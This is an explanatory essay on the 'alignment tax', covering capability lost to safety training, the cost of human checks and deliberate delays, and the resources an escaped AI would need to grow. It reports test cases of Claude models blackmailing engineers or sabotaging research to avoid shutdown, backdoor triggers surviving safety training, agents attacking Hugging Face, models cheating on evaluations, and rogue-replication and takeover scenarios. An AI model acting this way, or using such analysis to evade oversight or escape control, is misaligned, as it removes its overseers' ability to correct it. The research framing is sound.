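Differences of a point or two may mean nothing. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the 1.5B model's improvement from 30.0% to 33.3% was one more correct answer. Xie and colleagues used a 198-question version of GPQA, on which a model that answers half the questions correctly has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The best methods have brought the measured tax close to zero on some tests, but the tests are too imprecise to establish a small gain in capability from safety training.

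### Training for better behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is only part of alignment. A model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still deceive its developers to avoid being replaced. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of misbehaviour by changing the text a model is trained on before it becomes a chatbot.

Researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic text, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. On scenarios that matched the synthetic text, the model trained on that text chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model.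 On scenarios with no matching text, the figures were 6% and 40%. Most of the difference remained after both models received the same chatbot training.

The extra text lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when Tice and colleagues added it only near the end of pretraining. The version with the least extra text used one billion additional tokens, less than 0.2% of the total. They trained each version only once, so some of the 2–4 point loss may be chance. The models were also too weak to act on their own, and picking the right option on a test is easier than behaving well when there is a real incentive not to.

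*Thomson* (2026) found a similarly small loss of capability from retraining existing models of two sizes towards a new alignment target. The models gained about 75 points on that target, while their general capability scores changed by at most one point.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied more capable models. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research to avoid being shut down or to reach a goal. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

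In another dataset, users rather than the AI faced the ethical dilemmas, and the AI gave them careful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled them. The advice also improved behaviour in a broader audit, while the test-like examples did not. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications.

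These rates measure misalignment rather than capability, so they are only indirect evidence about the tax. If alignment training carries over to new situations, developers can use less of it and do not have to repeat it for each new kind of work. If it improves behaviour only on the test, the aligned side incurs the tax and still has an unaligned AI.

### From test scores to growth

As a crude conversion from test scores to growth rates, suppose safety training cuts growth by the same proportion as it cuts the average score. In the worst case from Huang and colleagues, growth falls by 49%, and an unaligned rival that starts with 1% of the aligned AI's holdings has to multiply its own about 13,000-fold to catch up. With the best result from rewording, growth falls by 16%, and the rival has to grow about five-trillion-fold. With the 4-point loss from alignment pretraining, it has to grow more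 than 10^24-fold. Only the crudest training would let the rival catch up before growth ran into physical limits, and developers have commercial reasons to avoid such training.

The conversion could be far too optimistic for long tasks. An AI that completes each step correctly 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. If safety training lowers its reliability to 98.5% per step, it succeeds 22% of the time. A loss of half a percentage point on a short test therefore removes two-fifths of its successes on a long task. The loss would be smaller if the AI could notice its mistakes and try again.

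These results also may not hold for larger models, because most of the experiments used open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, which are well behind the best current systems. The early results from Anthropic suggest that larger models lose less capability, and the full DeepSeek-R1 lost little on the one general test that SAVeR² reports for it. But neither result measures performance on the months-long projects that growth would depend on.

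A rival that escapes after safety training, like a disguised one, has lost the same capabilities as the aligned AI. Removing its refusals would be easy, as the copies in *Who Pays More for Safety?* show, but this would not restore lost mathematical ability. The aligned side is at a disadvantage only if the rival starts from a version without safety training, recovers the lost capabilities, or builds a better successor.

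Even a real gap in scores may cause only a one-off loss. Suppose safety training sets the aligned side back by three months of AI progress, and progress raises each side's growth rate from 60% to 600% a year before the rate levels off. The aligned side then reaches every growth rate three months late. Its total loss, in the exponent of the growth formula, is the delay in years multiplied by the rise in the rate, or 0.25 × 5.4 = 1.35. This divides its lead by e^1.35, or about 3.9, so a 100 to 1 lead shrinks to 26 to 1 and then stays constant.

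The gap would keep widening if safety training made AI worse at building its successors. Suppose each generation of unaligned AI doubles the capability of the last, while aligned AI improves only 1.9-fold. After ten generations, the aligned AI is 40% less capable than its rival, although each generation falls only 5% further behind. For this to happen, the loss has to affect AI research itself, recur in every generation, and persist despite the kind of improvements that researchers made in 2026, and the rival has to avoid it.

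A second route to a lasting gap is for safety training to take up a growing share of the aligned side's resources. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to keep a given risk below a fixed limit as

B = aN^α

where N is the size of the model. If the budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on safety shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. In experiments on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes. With an exponent of 0.48, a model 100 times larger needs about nine times the effort, so the share falls by more than nine-tenths.

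Other results were less reassuring. The estimated exponent for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a growing share. Canale also planted a hidden trigger that made the models misbehave. At most 256 training examples removed it when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes. The exponents for false answers and risky attitudes also rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale does not extend these results to frontier systems, but proves that, under the model's assumptions, the size of the tax is eventually determined by the risk with the highest exponent among those developers correct. A single risk with an exponent above 1 could therefore make the tax grow even if every other part of safety training added less to it.

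## What human oversight and deliberate delay cost in speed

Even an AI that lost no capability in safety training may have to wait for people. Someone reads its code before a company uses it, approves its purchases, or decides when to train its successor. These jobs take people about the same time no matter how fast the AI works, so a faster AI spends a larger share of its time waiting.

### The arithmetic of waiting

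Suppose a project used to take 100 days, five of them spent on checks that only people may do. An AI does the other 95 days' work 100 times as fast, in just under a day. The whole project now takes almost six days, so it goes about 17 times as fast as before. If the checks took only one day, the project would take about two days and go about 50 times as fast.

In general, let h now stand for the fraction of the original work time that has to stay at a human pace, and k for how many times faster AI does the rest. Then

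speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/k)

If people keep a share h of the work, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/h, however fast the AI becomes. That limit is 20 times if people keep 5% of the work and 100 times if they keep 1%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

An unaligned AI with no human checks would do the whole project k times as fast. If growth is proportional to the speed of work, the alignment tax is the fraction of that speed the aligned side gives up. The values of h and k in the table are illustrative, not measured.

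| Speed of AI on its own work (k) | Speed-up with 5% human work | Tax | Speed-up with 1% human work | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 5% | 2.0 | 1% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 31% | 9.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 17 | 83% | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 91 | 91% |

A checking rule that barely slows the aligned side today could therefore slow it greatly later, even if no one changes the rule. Under an 83% tax, a rival that starts 100 to 1 behind has to grow only about 250-fold to catch up, compared with ten-billion-fold under a 20% tax, so physical limits would protect the aligned side much less.

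The table probably overstates the tax, because the unaligned AI also has to wait for training runs, chip factories and laboratory experiments. If these take up 10% of the original work time on both sides and AI cannot speed them up, then with k at 100 the unaligned AI works about 9 times as fast as people did. An aligned AI for which human checks take up a further 5% of that time works about 6 times as fast, so the tax falls from 83% to 31%.

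The formula also assumes that the AI sits idle while people check its work. It could start other projects instead, but total output would still be limited by how many people were free to check it. If checking takes 5% of the effort of a project and everyone who used to do the other 95% becomes a checker, people can check 20 times as many projects as before, which is again 1/h. Checking also still delays each project, which matters most when one project must finish before the next can begin, as with successive generations of AI.

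### More code than releases

Software companies are a natural place to look for this bottleneck, because AI already writes much of their code and people still review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Developers propose changes to a program through pull requests, which another developer usually reviews before the changes go in. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

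Review evidently did not stop this firm from doubling its output. The result does not show that reviewers were as careful as before, since they may have skimmed, worked longer hours or used AI themselves. Developers with a target to meet may also have split their work into smaller changes, and a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices. A doubling is also too small a speed-up to test the formula where it matters, because with 5% human work and k at 2, the predicted tax is only 5%.

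Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a much larger gap between writing code and delivering a product. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, then by the formula, about 64% of the work behind a release still went at its old pace.

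That 64% includes deciding what to build, designing it, testing it and getting the parts to work together, so it doesn't measure how much oversight slows the work. An unaligned AI that sold software would have to do most of this as well, and would find it no easier than anyone else to get people to download the result. To isolate the effect of oversight, researchers would have to give the same AI to similar teams and vary only how much human approval each team needed.

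### Faster progress under supervision

Anthropic's progress has sped up even though people still direct its research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluators spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

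Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Staff told METR they used AI mostly as an assistant, although fully autonomous work might soon play a bigger part.

METR also collected informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive. It treated these as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a firmer number for one kind of work, reporting that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If AI made most tasks eight or twelve times as fast but the company as a whole only twice as fast, a little under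 half of the work did not speed up at all. This estimate is rough, because the periods differ and a benchmark score is not a quantity of work. As with the software releases, the slow part could be waiting for experiments to run rather than for approval.

Much of the human work at Anthropic is not yet an alignment tax. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Removing the researchers would therefore slow Anthropic down, and it would also slow down an unaligned AI of the same ability. Their involvement becomes a tax only when AI could do the work at least as well without them. METR's estimate can't be used to determine how fast Anthropic would move at that point with no oversight,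 because METR has no unsupervised company to compare it with.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It relies on an index of benchmarks, which may exaggerate real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the evidence would give others a roadmap for going faster.

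If the doubling is about right, an unaligned AI that escapes with a copy of a model and cannot improve it falls behind the supervised company, which now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. An escaped AI can take advantage of the delay from oversight only if it can do AI research too.

### Deliberate delay

A developer can also delay work on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with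 its progress by January.

Other delays have been longer or less planned. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after its Astra model proved extremely good at hacking.

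If six weeks of delay meant six weeks without growth, a 100 to 1 lead would fall to 93 to 1 against a rival growing at 60% a year, and to 50 to 1 against one growing at 600%. But other work continues when one training run stops. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That would leave the lead at about 96 to 1 against the rival growing at 600% a year.

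Lifland's estimate comes from a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. As AI improves in the simulation, it does more of the research that produces the next improvement. The forecasters choose the inputs, including how long it takes for the length of coding tasks AI can complete to double. Kokotajlo (2026) put this at four months in an April update, while Lifland preferred four and a half. To estimate a policy's effect, they compare when AI reaches certain abilities with and without the policy. Because the inputs are uncertain, they use wide ranges of values and report the median delay.

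They assumed that other research would continue during the six-week training delay. Anthropic can still run smaller experiments, find better training methods and improve its existing models, and some of what it learns will go into the postponed run. Lifland thought the simulation slightly underestimated the delay. Even so, the result depends on how much progress comes from pretraining, which outsiders have to guess. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well models predict text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with the idea.

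Amodei and Lifland may both be right. A company that releases a model six weeks late can lose customers for those six weeks, even if the delay sets back its next important capability by only a few days.

Some outsiders doubt the delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and have plenty to do in the meantime. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the company while they stayed there.

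### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Safety and security work is exempt. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six weeks if the company keeps it up, even though it looks like a smaller sacrifice. It would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

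The wait has more effect because it forces the company to do its research with older AI. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag as a rule that the AI used for research can be no more capable than what the company had trained a given number of months earlier. Research with weaker AI is slower, so the next model comes later, and the wait then applies to that model too.

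A simple equation gives the size of the effect in an extreme case. Suppose AI does all the work that produces growth, and every improvement has to wait L years before anyone can use it. If the growth rate would be g₀ without the wait, the rate g with the wait satisfies

g = g₀ × exp(−gL)

because the AI in use is weaker than the newest AI by a factor of exp(gL). With a wait of 14 days, growth falls from 60% a year to about 59%, a tax of 2%. Growth of 600% falls to about 496%, a tax of 17%. With a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, the taxes are 10% and 48%. A wait of fixed length, like a fixed amount of human checking, costs more as AI gets faster.

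A company could slow down much more by taking computers away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. The company would use the freed computers for customers and safety research, so it would lose less revenue than if it left them idle.

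A delay can slow the rival as well, so none of these estimates measures how much ground the slower side loses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models by training on their answers, copying methods that work and hiring people who know about them. If American companies held every model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more as AI takes over the research.

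The comparison with Chinese companies applies in part to unaligned AIs. An unaligned AI that improves itself by copying public models would also have to wait for them. But one that works inside the company, or has stolen the weights, can use a new model from the first day, so the 14-day wait would slow only the people who obeyed it.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

People can check an AI more quickly if it writes out its reasoning in words they understand. If the AI would think better or faster in another form, the aligned side loses some quality or speed by requiring this.

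DeepSeek's first reasoning model, trained without human examples, mixed languages in its reasoning. When training its successor, the company rewarded reasoning that kept to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance. However, keeping to one language is only a small part of making reasoning readable, and the model still reasoned in words.

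In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) went further and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to feed its internal activity straight into its next step of reasoning without turning it into text. On a logic test that required planning, this version answered 97% of questions correctly in about 14 steps each, while a version that reasoned in words answered 77.5% correctly in about 49. On school mathematics problems, the version that used words did better, with 43% correct against 34%, but the wordless version again took a third as many steps.

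So the effect of requiring readable reasoning depends on the task, and results from such a small, old model may not hold for current ones. If they did, a developer who insisted on readable reasoning would need several times as much computing power for some tasks. An unaligned AI could avoid this extra computation, but it would have to develop an unreadable method itself or find an existing one.

A developer can also get more readable reasoning by using a smaller model. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's performance while being easier to monitor. They call the extra computing power this requires a "monitorability tax".

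### Cheaper checks and costly mistakes

The most obvious way to reduce the bottleneck is to have AI help with the checking. If AI assistants let people finish their checks ten times as fast, checks that took 5% of the work time take 0.5%. With k at 100, the speed-up rises from 17 to 69 and the tax falls from 83% to 31%. As AI gets faster still, the tax would stay at 31% only if the checks sped up at the same rate. At some point people would have to stop looking at most of the work themselves and decide how far to trust the AI that checks it.

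Adding AI agents to check work does not always lead to more checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

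Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both should take little human time, since a person can set up either before the work begins. However, the results concern safety and do not show how much speed a team would lose by following the rules, or what would happen if the safety lead were itself unaligned.

Checking may raise growth if it prevents destructive mistakes. Suppose checks impose a 5% tax on an aligned side that would otherwise grow at 60% a year, which lowers its growth by three percentage points. A mistake that destroyed a fifth of its resources would set it back more than the checks would in seven years, so the checks raise growth overall if they prevent one such mistake every seven years. At an 83% tax, they would have to prevent one about every five months. Oversight that slows growth this much makes sense only if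 it guards against much worse mistakes, including those that would leave nobody to correct them.

An unaligned AI would also have to guard against serious mistakes, but it could do so at its own speed, without waiting for a person to understand the answer.

Anthropic's six-week delay can be judged in the same way, since it was partly meant to prevent theft of the weights. Suppose a theft would cut the aligned side's lead from 100:1 to 10:1, and losses are measured by the change in the logarithm of the lead. If growth stopped completely for six weeks, the delay would be worth it at 60% growth if it lowered the chance of theft by at least three percentage points. At 600% growth, it would have to lower the chance by at least 30 points. If Lifland is right that the real loss is two or three days, a reduction of about two points would be enough even at 600% growth.

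## How far an AI can grow without human institutions

An AI that had left human control would not have to wait for anyone's approval, but to grow it would still need income, computing power, electricity, repairs, new chips and physical labour. People supply nearly all of these today. They will sell some of them to anonymous customers, but others require contracts, permits or years of cooperation.

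### Income

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple condition for an AI to support itself financially. Its expected revenue over a period such as a week must cover what it spends on running the model, tools, server rental, transaction fees and repeating failed attempts.

There is little evidence on how much revenue an AI could earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design, on which leading agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Current models would probably do better.

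One cheap model reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. If it could earn as much as the blogging agent, every dollar it spent would bring back $1.19. Spending all of that income on more copies of itself would give it about 8,700 copies after a year. But those copies would publish 17 million posts a week, and the income per post would collapse long before then. An AI that can support one copy of itself may therefore not find enough customers to support a thousand.

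Crime has a similar limit. In 2024 METR described a threat it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid being shut down. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. But unless the market grows, an AI with 5% of it can grow only twentyfold there, even without any policing. In the earlier example with a 20% alignment tax, the rival had to grow ten-billion-fold to catch up. Nearly all of that growth would have to come from selling things people want or from taking over what others own.

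Some agents already handle their own money. On Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, agents issue digital tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that some survived and others died out under real market pressure. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two successors once its tokens reached a market value of $500,000, and the token holders voted on what the successors would be like. These agents depend on investors, who can lose interest at any time.

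AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for them, have set up marketplaces where they hire one another and pay in their own tokens. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) classed about 18% of the discussion there as economic, including talk of building up capital that humans could not control. This trade moves money between agents, so the population as a whole cannot pay for its servers unless someone outside it buys something.

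The people who launch such agents may also want a share of the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect that arrangements paying the developer will appear before fully independent agents do, because the developer has a reason to set them up. If the developer took half of the surplus in the blogging example, the AI would have about 110 copies after a year instead of 8,700.

### Computing power

An AI that rents a server can also get electricity, cooling, repairs and the use of chips that took thousands of people to make. None of those people has to know who the customer is. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, points out that an AI paying for its own computers would have nobody to turn it off.

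The AI would have fewer suppliers to choose from than an ordinary customer. Qu and colleagues note that agents have trouble using banks because they lack a person's legal identity, although some computing services accept cryptocurrency. In 2024 METR estimated that gaming chips sold to the public made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running AI. If the AI had to pay 20% more for computing power than its rivals, the cheap model in the example would cost just over $200 a week and stop making a profit. A modest extra cost can therefore stop growth when margins are thin, but it would hardly matter to an AI that earned ten times what it spent.

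Shutdowns reduce growth in the same way. Qu and colleagues observe that a population of agents persists only if new copies start up faster than existing ones are shut down. At the blogging agent's margin, computing companies and the police could stop the population growing by shutting down 16% of the copies each week before those copies earned anything. If each copy earned ten times its cost, they would have to shut down 90%.

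Stolen computing power costs the thief very little, but the supply can end suddenly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that human thieves used a key stolen from METR to consume about $600,000 worth of AI services in three weeks. At a dollar an hour each, about 1,200 agents could have run the whole time for that amount. METR got the credits free from a developer and had no way to cap spending on them, whereas a paying customer would probably have noticed the bill.

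Household electronics are a poor substitute for a data centre. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a million tokens would take a month. This is too slow for most work people would pay for.

### A forecast for November 2026

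Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, imagined how large a population of such agents might become. In this variation on the scenario *AI 2027*, someone releases a sufficiently capable model to the public in mid-2026, and people launch copies of it with some starting money. By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running uncontrolled. Of these, 70% focus on earning money, 20% on cyberwarfare, 3% on destruction and 7% on other goals. By about April 2027, there are a million. Tenfold growth in five months is about 550% a year, close to the 600% in the earlier examples.

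Most of the AI agents that earn money in this scenario send their profits to the people or companies that launched them, so their growth would make those people and companies richer. These agents do what those people want, so most of the imagined population would not count as unaligned AI, even though nobody could easily switch it off. Only agents that kept their earnings for their own purposes would be building a rival power.

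By early December 2026, nobody had reported a population like this. In May, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly knew of no language model that had copied itself from machine to machine outside a test, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AIs had broken into outside systems and broken out of their test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

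The nearest case was in July, when about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how the agents had coordinated. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. They used computers without permission, but other people were paying for all of those computers. OpenAI began shutting the agents down on 19 July, after its monitoring flagged the activity.

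To support itself, an agent with a wallet and a rented server still has to find customers every week, and the evidence that agents can do this for long is weak. ITWeb makes this step sound easier than it is when it argues that "procurement, not research" separates these agents from self-supporting ones, on the grounds that anyone can already buy the necessary payment systems and computing power. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, took the July attack as a sign that an escape could happen soon.

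Agents might also have escaped without anyone noticing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. But running 100,000 instances at a dollar an hour each would cost nearly $900 million a year, and the customers or victims who supplied that money would probably notice something. A few hundred instances would need only a few million dollars a year. The lack of reports of escaped agents is therefore fairly good evidence against a population of the size Ånestrand imagined, but weak evidence against a small one.

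### METR's later view

The population did not appear, even though AI improved quickly. In November 2025 METR thought it very unlikely that OpenAI's models would be capable of rogue replication within six months if current trends continued. Part of its case relied on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then OpenAI's newest coding model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR projected a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026 in the worst case, and it thought that even 20 hours would be too short for rogue replication.

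In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The projection was for OpenAI's models and falls within this range, so the result does not disprove it, but the margin of safety had mostly gone. By June the measure had become hard to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

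METR's other reason for doubt was that agents do worse on messy real-world tasks than on tests. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming tasks but still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An AI that has to support itself while the police and banks look for it needs to be much more reliable than that. Nothing on record since then contradicts this argument, though it will weaken as agents become more reliable.

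METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected agents to become able to make such deployments substantially more robust in the following months. A rogue deployment inside a company is easier to sustain than an independent one because it runs on computers the company pays for, but this also limits its size to the computing capacity the company leaves unmonitored.

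### Electricity, repairs and robots

Rented servers meet an AI's physical needs only while people keep them running. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) gives this dependence as the main reason not to fear today's AI, which needs people to supply electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks no AI is close to that.

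Nobody has reported an AI that owns or runs its own power supply, so AIs probably still depend on people for electricity. But people can unplug an AI only if they know which machines it is using and agree to turn them off. In Ånestrand's scenario, there are so many rogue AIs that governments could eliminate them only by shutting down most data centres, which they cannot afford to do. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and stay in control while it still needed people for important physical work.

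In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes what AIs would have to do if everyone died. They would first have to use robots to maintain the power plants, buildings and chips they already had. They could then run more copies of themselves without building anything, by making their code more efficient or training smaller models to do the same work. This kind of growth needs nobody's consent even today, although an aligned AI can use the same improvements. Eventually the efficiency gains would run out, and the AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, and construct new buildings and power stations. Cotra thinks a population that could do all this might exist within five years.

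Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement about the date concerns robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly need better AI to control them. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, because human hands have far better touch and control, and a robot may need repairs after days while a human body can work for decades. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them on a university campus six years earlier but still have not, although the company has grown.

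If factories made 10,000 fully capable humanoid robots in one year and doubled their output every year after that, there would be about 10 million robots after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen, assuming none wore out. This fits Lee's estimate that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra's forecast of ten years can still be right if today's robots count as the start of the trend, if fewer robots are enough, or if output grows faster.

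Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest. The remaining work would be spread around the world. If an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the machines cannot. An AI without legal standing would therefore need cooperation or control in many places at once.

Cotra also suggests that very intelligent AIs might grow without millions of robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades of work on a quite different kind of technology. If it happened quickly, the physical limits on an AI's growth could disappear suddenly, and past growth rates would be a poor guide to later growth.

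### New chips

Robots might not speed up chip production much at first. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, considers an AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that even if capable humanoid robots arrived immediately, chip output would grow by 8.4–9.1% a year over the next two to three years, compared with 7% without the AI. Output of the most advanced chips would grow by 16.8–18.2% instead of 14%. The estimate does not cover AI that invents a completely different way of making chips.

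If the estimate is right, an AI could keep growing at 60% a year, compounded continuously, only by obtaining a rising share of the world's advanced chips. If it started with 1% of them and its holdings grew at that rate while the total grew by 18% a year, it would own half after about nine years. The chips' owners and manufacturers could refuse to sell. More efficient software could ease the shortage for a while by letting the AI do more with each chip.

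Chip supply also limits the aligned side's growth, but that side includes the companies that make chips. When chips are scarce, these companies decide who gets them, so being a customer they trust becomes more valuable.

### Legitimacy as an asset

A lawful developer can buy all these things openly, in large quantities and years in advance, and it can also borrow. Suppose money invested in AI earns 20% a year, and a company can borrow as much as it already owns at 5% interest. It earns 20% on both its own money and the loan, minus 5% interest on the loan, so its wealth grows by 35% a year. An AI that cannot borrow grows by 20%. These numbers are invented, and borrowing also magnifies losses, but the example shows how legitimacy can add to growth every year rather than only once.

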